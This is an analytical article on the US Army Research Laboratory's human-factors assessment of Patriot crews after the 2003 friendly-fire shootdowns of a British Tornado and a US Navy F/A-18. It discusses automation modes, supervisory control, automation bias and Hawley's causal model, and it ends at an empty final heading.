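# The US Army's human-factors assessment of Patriot crews after the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

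## Patriot, its crews and the two shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles. A battery finds targets with its own radar and fires guided missiles at them from launchers on trailers. The Army fielded the system in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft. Since 1988 it has upgraded Patriot several times to also hit tactical ballistic missiles, short-range rockets that coast and fall onto their target after the motor burns out. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. The military calls the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces fratricide.

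The following year the general commanding Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the shootdowns had happened. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, led the work and wrote much of the public record of it. As Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017), he had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and in 1992 he had warned Army developers against relying on its automatic mode. He therefore already had a view of the system when he began studying the shootdowns.

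### Who sits where

A battery's crew works in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter with two consoles. The station is the only part of a battery with people in it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, and the tactical control assistant gives the launch command. A third soldier handles communications with headquarters and the other batteries.

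A battalion consists of several batteries and has its own shelter, the Information and Coordination Central. An Army field-manual chapter, *Patriot Air Defense System*, places two more people there, a tactical director and an assistant, with a panel between them that shows the status of every battery in the battalion. The director talks to the brigade's director on one voice circuit about what an object is, and the assistant talks to the brigade's assistant on another about engaging it. The Air Force has operational control of Patriot units in the field, but in 2003 a battery could fire in self-defence without asking permission.

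### One engagement, in two modes

An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer opens a track, a record of the object's position, motion and type. The computer then classifies the object by comparing its flight with stored criteria, labeling it an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another type, such as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery. A wrong label is called a misclassification. The next step is identification, which marks the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. The battery sends a coded radio query, known as Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The crew can also use information from outside the system at this step, such as a report from battalion or another radar.

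In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the computer launches at a qualifying track unless an operator stops it, so an officer who is unsure and does nothing allows the launch. The detection, labels and display can be the same in both modes. In either mode, the computer sends the launch command to a launcher by cable or radio and steers the missile towards the target, and an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

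The second kind of work is supervisory control, in which a person watches an automated process and intervenes when needed. Psychologists distinguish it from manual control because the person's task is different. In automatic mode, the crew's job is to notice, in time to intervene, the rare track that the computer has got wrong.

Ballistic missiles leave crews little time to act, which pushes them towards automatic mode. Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a set of MIT course slides, puts the flight of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes. It allows about 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify it and another 20 to pick a launcher and load the data. These timings are unsourced and reliable only to an order of magnitude. If they are roughly right, a practised crew could handle one missile by hand, but several at once would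 be much harder. Hawley thinks the details of even a single ballistic-missile engagement are too complex and too fast for direct human control, and accepts that a mass attack calls for a high level of automation. In 2003 there was also a worry that Iraqi warheads might carry chemicals, so commanders wanted to intercept them high up, which meant firing sooner.

When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system built to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley's early studies had found the engagement software too brittle for use against aircraft. A brittle automated system handles the cases its designers foresaw but can fail badly on unusual or ambiguous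 cases just outside them. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army became convinced that it worked.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, also examined Patriot's performance in the 2003 war. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust the software. The Board thought this design was right for heavy missile attacks but poorly matched to the 2003 war, in which Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft.

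### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Late on 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A, the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles picked it up. The battery crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and the IFF query brought no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The missile hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and the navigator. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The RAF's board of inquiry found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. It also concluded that the aircraft's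 IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the aircrew had no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that could have identified the aircraft.

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder for the misidentification. It found no negligence by the battery's crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense".

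It is unclear whether the battery fired in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", by which it means out of direct contact with its battalion, not in automatic mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to relay messages by radio through a neighbouring unit. The Ministry also writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, while Hawley's account implies automatic. Because the mode is uncertain, the Tornado shootdown is weak evidence for any claim about how automatic mode in particular affects a crew.

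Without the missing equipment, the crew had a less complete picture of the surrounding airspace. The RAF board thought that with a fuller picture they would probably have recognised the track as friendly. They lacked situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Hawley takes the term from psychology, where it describes a person's state of mind, but that state depends on the information the person receives. The Defense Science Board found that the coalition's air defence systems generally shared data poorly, and that a battery in the field could be "very much alone".

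### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Eleven days later, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Hawley, a Patriot unit's display showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The batteries were in automatic mode, and when the tactical director at battalion ordered launchers brought to ready, a launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, Patriot's newest missile at the time, which carries its own radar seeker and destroys its target by ramming it. The seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to one of the F/A-18s. The hit killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

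Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a first battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the coordination centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. Each report made the other units more confident that they were tracking a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

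In both accounts, Patriot fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. They differ on whether the track was a real aircraft that the system had mislabeled or no real object at all. The difference affects the remedy, because better classification criteria would help with the first problem but do little for the second. Hawley has given both versions. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), which appeared ten years before *Patriot Wars*, described the F/A-18 as an aircraft that the system had misclassified. The later version may well be better informed, because members of his project had read documents from the official boards of inquiry, whose reports are classified, and Central Command's summary did not explain how operators could mistake a plane for a much faster missile. However, that version relies on Hawley's account alone, given fourteen years after the event.

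### Two engagements in eleven

American batteries fired on eleven targets in the war, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Hawley reports this as a fratricide rate of 18%, which prompted the request for his assessment. The nine missile engagements are not seriously disputed. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims that all nine missiles were destroyed, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

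The 18% figure accurately describes what happened, but it is close to worthless as an estimate of how often Patriot would hit a friend if the same crews fought the same sort of war again. If each engagement is independent and has the same chance of fratricide, two fratricides in eleven engagements are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any chance from about 2% to about 52%. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the engagements were not independent. They shared software, training and rules, and commanders changed how they used the launchers after the Tornado was shot down.

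The 18% is a rate per engagement, so it depends on how many missiles Iraq fired and where they were heading. Had Iraq fired ninety missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and had Patriot engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have come to about 2%. Patriot units left another six missiles alone because of their predicted impact area, according to a Central Command spokesperson cited in Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

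A pilot would want to know the risk per flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) counts 41,404 coalition sorties between 19 March and 18 April, a period that covers both shootdowns. Two losses in that many sorties is about one in 21,000, with a 95% range from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. The calculation should use only flights within range of a Patriot battery, but nobody has published that number. The Air Force total excludes special operations flights and Army helicopters. It includes thousands of tanker and transport sorties, some of which may never have come near a battery, while others must have passed several. With some 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot radars "in the millions".

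The same events therefore give a high error rate when measured against missile symbols and a low one when measured against friendly flights, and both rates are correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software had labelled one friendly sortie in every 10,000 as a missile. Over the whole war, crews would have seen about four false missiles and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been wrong, even though the software was right about 99.99% of friendly flights. Crews who watch it handle thousands of aircraft correctly have good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it on the few tracks that carry a missile symbol, which are the ones they might shoot at. Automation bias is reliance on an automated system beyond what its record justifies. According to Hawley, it leads operators to stop monitoring properly and to do what the machine recommends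 without thinking about it.

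## Theory and experiments on people who supervise automated air defence

By 2003 psychologists had spent more than twenty years studying people who supervise automated machines, mostly in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) summarised that research for Army commanders, designers and trainers. Most of it gave reason to expect that Patriot crews would have trouble. But little of it came from air defence, and some findings fit the two shootdowns much better than others.

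### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer, developed the theory of supervisory control while thinking about spacecraft, which can be too far away for a controller on the ground to steer in real time. He objected to the common idea that a machine is either manual or automatic. In 1992 he set out a scale of ten levels, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the possible actions.
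3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one action.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It does everything and takes no account of the person.

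Hawley and colleagues reproduce the scale without placing Patriot on it, but semi-automatic mode clearly corresponds to level 5 and automatic mode to level 6. Bertuccelli calls the same two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Although the levels are adjacent, Hawley describes the step from semi-automatic to automatic mode as a break with everything before it. In semi-automatic mode Patriot was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that preceded it.

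Assigning a single level of automation to the whole weapon would be misleading, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2000 that designers should choose the level for each function, after asking how reliable the machine is at that function and what happens when it fails. Patriot's computer classifies tracks automatically in both modes. Only the decision to fire changes, from level 5 in semi-automatic mode to level 6 in automatic mode. An operator in semi-automatic mode who has no grounds for questioning a label will probably approve what the computer recommends, in which case the two modes have much the same result.

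Hawley (1994) made a similar complaint in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, nine years before the war. Semi-automatic mode kept operators busy with keyboard entries and switch actions that he thought the machine should do. The procedure gave commanders the impression that people had a meaningful role, which he doubted. If he was right, the mode the Tornado battery was in matters less than it seems.

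### The supervisor's dilemma

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in her essay *Ironies of Automation*. Designers install an automatic controller because they expect it to do the job better than a person, and then they keep a person to check its work. That person needs a high level of expertise to know what correct behaviour looks like. But if anyone could specify correct behaviour completely, a computer could carry it out faster and more reliably. The person is therefore most useful in the cases nobody specified, which also tend to be the hardest.

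Patriot crews must also decide whether to veto within the same few seconds or minutes that lead them to use automatic mode. Making the automation more reliable does not necessarily help. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied people doing a simulated command and control task and found that the more reliable the automation was, the more its failures harmed performance.

A person who is worse than the computer at classifying tracks can still catch some of its errors if he has information that the computer lacks, such as the route of a returning aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little information of that kind. Even an attentive supervisor has little chance of correcting the computer if its output is all he has to go on.

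Even an alert and well-informed supervisor may have good reason to let the machine fire. Bertuccelli compares a missile that gets through, which might kill thousands, with a mistaken launch, which would kill fewer than ten. Suppose an officer wants only to minimise expected deaths. Let *p* be the probability that the missile on the display is real, *M* the deaths if a real one gets through, and *F* the deaths if the target is a friend. Firing is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). With *F* at 10 and *M* at 1,000, the threshold is about 1%. If a crew saw four false missiles for every nine real ones, an officer who followed this rule would fire at all thirteen.

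The Tornado battery believed that it was itself the target, so fewer lives seemed to be at stake. With three soldiers in the shelter and two men in the aircraft, the threshold for firing rises to 40%. This arithmetic is crude, since it assumes that the interceptor always works and that nobody outside the shelter is in danger. But it shows that firing on the system's classification need not be automation bias, and that an equally reliable classification might justify firing at a supposed ballistic missile but not at a supposed anti-radiation missile.

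### How supervision fails

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, as Patriot crews must when waiting for missiles. In *The Psychology of Vigilance* (1982), Davies and Parasuraman reported that even highly motivated people have difficulty keeping their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers have tried to counter this by making operators keep a log, but Hawley and colleagues point out that people can write log entries without thinking about what they mean. Failing vigilance explains little about the 2003 shootdowns, however, because the crews saw the missile symbols and reacted to them but misunderstood what they stood for.

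That is a failure of situation awareness, and automation can cause it by hiding what the supervisor needs to know. *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, Barnett and Holmquist's paper on the Army's plans for robotic weapons, gives the example of a Boeing 747 that began to lose power in one engine at 41,000 feet in 1985. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not realise how serious the problem was. When the autopilot could no longer cope, the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before the pilots regained control. Hawley noted in 1994 that much of Patriot's logic is fixed in software, where operators cannot see it. A crew that sees a label without the rule behind it will find it hard to tell a close match from a loose one. The Tornado case fits this well, since the aircraft met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile only because those criteria were so broad.

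A supervisor who does notice a problem then has to take over, which is slow. In a 1984 study of factory automation, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reported evidence that operators who had been out of the control loop were slower to detect an abnormal situation and took longer to respond correctly. According to Barnett and Holmquist, part of the delay comes from having to work out how much of the task the machine has already done. They also cite 1991 research by Nadine Sarter in which pilots went back to manual control with little difficulty in routine flight but made numerous errors when conditions were abnormal. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute in abnormal conditions. Studies of factories and cockpits cannot establish whether a better-prepared Patriot crew could have reached the right answer in that time.

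Over months and years, people also lose skills when a machine does the work for them. Boehm-Davis and colleagues wrote in a 1983 report on a workshop that NASA held with the aviation industry that automatic operation deprives pilots of practice in flying manually. Bainbridge worried more about the next generation. The first supervisors of an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could draw on that knowledge, but their successors would never acquire it. David Hopkin made a related point about air traffic control in 1992, that choosing from a computer's list of solutions does not require the understanding needed to devise one. Failure to acquire a skill seems more relevant to Patriot than decay, which implies that the soldiers once had the skill.

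Aptitude, as well as practice, separates good operators from poor ones. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, a RAND study by Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), compared the influence of experience, training and scores on the aptitude test that Army recruits take. Moving up one category on the test made at least as much difference as a year of experience or frequent training. Operator and unit experience had the next largest effect.

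The remaining danger is a false sense of security. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automation bias in the 1990s, found that relying on automated decisions can make people less attentive to information that contradicts those decisions. In an experiment they published with two colleagues in 1998, pilots in a simulator received an automated warning of an engine fire, which the other instruments did not confirm. According to Barnett and Holmquist's summary, the pilots responded to the warning without checking whether there was a fire.

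This experiment resembles the Tornado shootdown, except that the pilots had instruments that contradicted the warning, while the battery crew had almost nothing that contradicted the label. The silence of the aircraft's transponder was also consistent with the label. The crew may well have trusted the machine too much in general, but on that track they had little contrary evidence to neglect. The F/A-18 shootdown is a better candidate for excessive trust. On Central Command's account, a second battery's report appeared to confirm the first, although both came from the same type of radar and computer. Because both reports could contain the same error, the second should have added much less confidence than an independent report would.

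Research on trust also suggests that crews would at some point react the opposite way and distrust the automation. John Lee and Neville Moray found in 1992 that people are slow to regain trust in automation after it fails. Bertuccelli was puzzled that Patriot crews kept using automatic mode even though false tracks had been a known problem since 1991. The stakes he listed may explain this, since a crew can distrust the machine and still think that switching it off is too dangerous.

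### Experiments with Patriot officers

Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick, who worked for a firm of decision researchers in Virginia, tested people who knew the Patriot system to find out whether the order in which information arrives changes what an officer decides. In principle it should not, unless the order is itself a clue, because the probability that a track is hostile given two facts is the same whichever fact came first.

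*Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (1992) was Adelman and Bresnick's first publication on the subject. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) describes an experiment with Patriot officers using the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss. The officers received the same information about a track in different sequences. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed how they identified the track and what they did about it. The researchers had predicted this from a theory of how people update their beliefs one piece of information at a time, and they planned to test whether a different display would remove the effect.

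Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* summarises later research in which the effect appeared in two-person teams as well as in individuals, so having a second person at the next console did not prevent it. The direction of the effect depended on whether officers could explain away the latest piece of information. If they could, they gave more weight to the earlier information, and if they could not, they gave more weight to the latest piece.

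Suppose two officers receive the same facts about a track in a different order. The first sees it flying along a safe corridor and then learns that it has not answered the IFF query. He may decide that the transponder is broken and go on treating the track as a friend. The second learns of the silence first. He may already suspect an enemy by the time he sees that the track is in the corridor, and may conclude that the enemy is using the corridor for cover.

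Patriot partly fixes the order in which crews receive evidence, because the computer classifies a track before anyone identifies it. The crew that shot down the Tornado first saw the track labelled as an anti-radiation missile, then got no answer to their query. Missiles have no transponders, so the silence was consistent with the label. If the crew had first seen the track as an aircraft descending towards a friendly base, the same silence might have suggested a fault. This interpretation is plausible, but neither the experiments nor the public accounts of the shootdown can confirm it.

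Adelman also worked on a study that came closer to supervision itself. He, Bresnick and three others gave people a simulated air defence task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to each case, to help them. The team published the results in 1993, and Hawley's 1994 note reports them. The participants let the machine handle more of the tracks and spent the time they saved on the cases that the rules ranked as high priority. But they handled less critical, yet still important, cases worse than people working without the aid, because they paid less attention to whatever the rules had ranked low. A friendly aircraft that the software has labelled a missile is a different problem. The rules rank it high, so it gets extra attention, but that helps only if the person is willing to doubt the label.

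### From the simulator to the war

In a simulator, Adelman and Bresnick could present the same facts in a different order and attribute any difference in the results to the order. Nobody can test the effect of the communications failure on the night of 22 March in the same way, because the events can't be rerun with working communications.

Estimating how often a crew will go wrong in combat is much harder. To measure how people respond to a machine's errors, an experimenter has to show them a fair number of errors in a few hours. A crew in Iraq might see thousands of aircraft handled correctly for each false report of a missile. People who expect few failures check less often, so experiments may make supervisors look more alert than they are in the field. On the other hand, hesitating in a simulator endangers nobody, so an officer can question a track there that he would fire on in combat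 if he thought it was coming for him. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The choice of participants also matters. In 1993 Hawley was designing a simulator for research on air defence automation and planned to use a simplified game that people could master in two or three days. Such a game would be suitable for comparing two displays, but it could show little about what a soldier with years of experience notices on a real screen. Adelman and Bresnick avoided this problem by using Patriot officers. However, they were testing judgement about information, which makes different demands from a long watch over an automatic system.

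In 2004 Bertuccelli suggested that Patriot was "virtually unstudied" in terms of supervisory control. That overstates the case, because the Army has done many studies of Patriot operators, but he was right about supervisory control in particular. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, a later team that included an Army psychologist, still found little information on how soldiers exercise supervisory control in air defence.

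### The warning before the war

Hawley says that the Army had fair warning of all this. In the earlier Safeguard system, operators gave the go-ahead and the computer then fought the battle. According to Hawley, the Army included automatic mode in Patriot because it was available from Safeguard and because some Cold War emergencies might call for it. His evidence for the connection is what one unnamed engineer told him, so it is hearsay, though plausible. Whether it is true matters little, because software that cannot cope with ambiguous tracks is equally dangerous wherever it came from.

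It matters more whether early studies really found the software too brittle for use against aircraft. *Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators* (Hawley, Howard and Martellaro, 1982) supports Hawley's statement that he was working on such systems at the time, but it covers how to measure and model an operator's performance, so it is not evidence about the software. The Army was certainly paying for research on how to divide work between people and computers. Its Research Institute published *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) the year after Patriot entered service.

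Hawley says his 1992 warning to developers "got nowhere". He wrote a paper to focus the discussion but did not publish it. The closest contemporary check on his account is his 1994 note for the Army Research Institute, which covers work from October 1992 to September 1993. He later recalled the project ending in late 1992, so the dates do not quite agree. According to the note, the contract ended for lack of funds before the planned experiments on soldiers and automation could begin.

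The note confirms much of what he says. It warns that automation can leave operators unaware of the situation and let their skills decay, and that the result can be "catastrophic system failure". It criticises developers for treating supervisors as manual operators with more complicated equipment. It also warns, drawing on David Woods's work on what he called clumsy automation, that operators easily lose track of which mode a system is in. This fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready without knowing, or without remembering, that the batteries were in automatic mode.

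Other parts of the note are less prophetic. It never mentions the danger of shooting down a friendly aircraft or advises against automatic mode. Hawley was then looking for a better kind of automation, with settings between Patriot's two modes. Operators might, for instance, identify some tracks almost by hand and leave the engagement to the machine. He also thought that good computer aids might allow satisfactory performance with much less training, if the harder decisions moved up to higher headquarters with more skilled staff. He complained that operators did not use automated systems to their full potential, which is nearly the opposite of trusting them too much.

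Hawley describes the 1992 paper as the first version of the 2005 report, though the published text does not mention an earlier version. The report discusses the shootdowns and the boards of inquiry, so at least part of it was written after those events. About a third of its references appeared after 1992. Nearly all the research it cites on vigilance, slow re-entry and lost skill was available in 1992, and Hawley could have drawn the same conclusions from it then. But the studies it cites on automation bias came out in 1996 or later, so in 1992 he would have had the least evidence for over-reliance on the machine, which he later called a major contributor to the shootdowns.

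Saying that the warning was "ignored" may also be too strong. The 1992 paper circulated privately. The Army Research Institute distributed the 1994 note only through two government document services, where a Patriot officer would have had to search for it. Hawley recalls that the developers he spoke to in person rejected his advice, but none of them has published an account of those conversations.

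After the war Hawley gave the old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team read it and, Hawley recalls, told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley himself thinks his field is very good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with a badly integrated machine, but very weak at predicting when they will make them or how many they will make. That number would have mattered to a general deciding in 1992 whether to pay for longer training.

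## The 2004 investigation and the culture of trusting the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss and was chief of air defence artillery, the Army branch that operates Patriot. In an email about the crews, he asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" and described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The laboratory's representative at Fort Bliss passed the email on, and Hawley's director forwarded it to him with the message "???". Hawley, who describes the shootdowns as "incidents waiting to happen", recalls replying that he knew what Vane was talking about and was not surprised.

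*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that Vane became convinced human performance was part of the problem after reviewing the conclusions of the boards of inquiry. He complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators, a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and "absolute trust in automation". These complaints do not all describe the same failing, since a soldier can watch the screen closely and still believe everything on it.

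The wording of the complaint about trust also varies. When Hawley retold the story in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he quoted Vane as complaining of "unwarranted trust". That is much easier to prove than absolute trust, because it requires only that crews relied on the system more than its record justified, not that they never questioned it. Both versions come from the analysts, not from Vane himself.

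Vane wanted to know "how we got to the OIF incidents", where OIF stands for Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American name for the invasion. He did not want another analysis of the two engagements, which the boards had already covered. Hawley took him to be asking how the branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, so the analysts went back through years of decisions by people who were nowhere near Iraq in 2003. Vane had already concluded that crews trusted the machine too much, so the analysts set out to explain that trust and had less reason to ask whether he was right.

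### How the team worked

The analysts named their work the Patriot Vigilance project after Vane's complaint. They began in spring 2004, spent most of the summer and autumn on the assessment, and briefed Vane in October. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate.

Hawley calls the method a critical incident assessment, a close study of particular failures to find the conditions that produced them. The team followed Sidney Dekker in investigating human error. He advises investigators to work out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. The team followed the social scientist Robert Yin on case studies and took from him the idea of a logic model, a diagram of boxes and arrows showing how one condition is supposed to lead to the next.

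Hawley does not report how many people the team interviewed, or whether any were soldiers on duty during the shootdowns. This is a serious gap, because the last step of the model concerns what those soldiers believed. The boards may well have taken their testimony, but the boards' reports are classified. The team observed training more than a year after the shootdowns, so its observations are evidence about pre-war training only if little had changed in between.

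An earlier report, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), described the same work more ambitiously, as a "root cause analysis". Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), who studied the historical record of fratricide, discuss the problems of analysing incidents to find root causes. One difficulty is that the root depends partly on where the investigator stops. With the Tornado, Central Command stopped at the aircraft's transponder. The RAF board went on to Patriot's classification criteria, and Hawley's team went back to how the designers had divided the work between soldiers and computer. All three could be right, since removing any one of these causes might have saved the aircraft.

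### The causal model

Hawley's model begins with undisciplined automation, which he defines as automating functions and then using them without due regard for the effects on human performance. The definition comes from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called it "abuse".

In their 2005 report, Hawley and colleagues describe how ideas about dividing work between people and machines developed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed giving each function to whichever did it better. A critic named Jordan objected in 1963 that people and machines complement each other and should share functions. By 1970 some favored letting the machine do everything it could, an approach usually credited to Alphonse Chapanis. They argued that reliable machines cost less than reliable people, and that many systems performed better overall with most of the work automated.

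This approach leaves people with whatever is too difficult or too expensive to automate. The remaining tasks may be too much for them, or so little that their attention drifts. The tasks may also not form a coherent job, and then operators cannot form a working understanding of what the machine is doing. Patriot fits this description. In automatic mode, an officer does not classify tracks but is supposed to know when a classification is wrong.

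According to Hawley, Patriot's designers and testers gave little explicit attention to the tasks left to crews, whether crews could reasonably do them, how crews should be trained for them, or how reliable the whole system would be with soldiers included. They assumed that operators would make up for known weaknesses in track classification, and nobody tested that assumption.

A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training, tactics and units' standing procedures did not reflect it. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and ways to recognise an aircraft without a reply from its transponder.

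Hawley writes that users either were not told about the problem or were told and did little, but he does not say which. Trusting the system was reasonable for crews who had not been told, so the culture was much more at fault if units knew and carried on as before.

The claim that tests had given warning has some outside support. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), published well before the laboratory began its work, quotes Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's director of operational testing. He said that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems when air defence systems tried to tell friend from foe, and that fixing them "clearly was not a priority". But communications problems are a different fault from misclassification, so Coyle confirms a general neglect of test results but not the neglect of the particular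 results Hawley has in mind.

Besides the neglected faults, Hawley cites a "fascination with and blind faith in technology", which grew after the 1991 Gulf War and became a norm of trusting the system. Training based on routine drills reinforced the norm, and the branch tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The last factor is automation misuse, specifically automation bias. Hawley argues that by the time the first missile was fired in 2003, crews were already disposed to accept whatever the machine recommended.

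Much of this structure came from existing theory. Parasuraman and Riley had already argued that what they called abuse by designers could promote misuse by operators, and in Armed Forces Journal Hawley reduces the team's findings to these two themes. The theory makes the model plausible, but the team could have used it to draw the beginning and end of the diagram before reading any files on Patriot. The investigation added the material in between about tests, the Gulf War, training and postings, and the case for applying the theory to Patriot depends on that material.

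Hawley adds that developers and users "edged into" the situation. Each upgrade automated more of the work, until crews had become supervisors while the branch's training, procedures and staffing still treated them as manual operators. In 2017 he described a more abrupt change, when crews switched to automatic mode against the first Scud in 1991. A gradual change would help to explain why nobody responded to it, but an abrupt one is harder to excuse because the crews and their commanders knew they had changed modes. Both accounts can be true if the equipment changed gradually but crews suddenly began using it differently.

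### How success in 1991 fed trust

Hawley writes that Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Users believed that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado shootdown contradicted this belief. The F/A-18 shootdown did so only if the software mislabelled the jet. If the missile track instead came from radar interference, the crews' mistake was to assume that a symbol on the screen stood for a real object.

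Hawley traces this confidence in the system to 1991. MIT Technology Review recounts that during the Gulf War the Army claimed Patriots were regularly shooting down Scuds, and President George H. W. Bush praised the weapon to a cheering crowd of employees of Raytheon, its manufacturer. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war "very full of itself". This self-congratulation made it complacent, which led to unwarranted reliance on automatic mode. Units that might have pressed the developers to fix the classification errors accepted the developers' lack of urgency.

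Patriot's performance in 1991 was disputed within a year. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, told a House committee in April 1992 that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. Hawley cites Postol but takes no side. The analysts seem to have initially shared some of the confidence in the 1991 record that they were investigating. In 2005 Hawley and colleagues wrote that Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles had "dramatically demonstrated" the usefulness of automation. By 2007 Hawley was calling the same record a "seeming success".

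Even a perfect record against Scuds would not have justified trusting the computer to tell missiles from aircraft. Destroying a Scud shows that Patriot can hit a real missile. Learning how often the system labels friendly aircraft as missiles requires watching it track a great many friendly aircraft. The Army did have some evidence of that kind. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, when automatic mode had trouble classifying or identifying tracks, but gives no number. Because nobody was shot down, an officer could take a close call as a sign that the safeguards worked, though it might equally have been a warning that they had nearly failed.

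People's trust in a machine should depend on how reliable it is. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They wanted training to cover how reliable a system is, why it fails, and which situations cause it to fail. A crew that knew only that Patriot had beaten the Scuds lacked this information. Hawley and Mares wrote that operators have to walk a "fine line" between blind faith and wholesale mistrust. In 2003, a crew that refused to believe its display would have left the people it was defending exposed to nine real missiles.

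Some senior officials remained confident in Patriot after the shootdowns. On 9 April 2003, a week after the F/A-18 was lost, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told a Senate panel that Patriot's overall performance was "very good", though he acknowledged that there could be lingering problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. His testimony is evidence of institutional confidence that does not depend on Hawley. But Kadish was defending the weapon to the senators who fund it, so his testimony is a poor guide to what Patriot crews believed.

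### Was the trust absolute?

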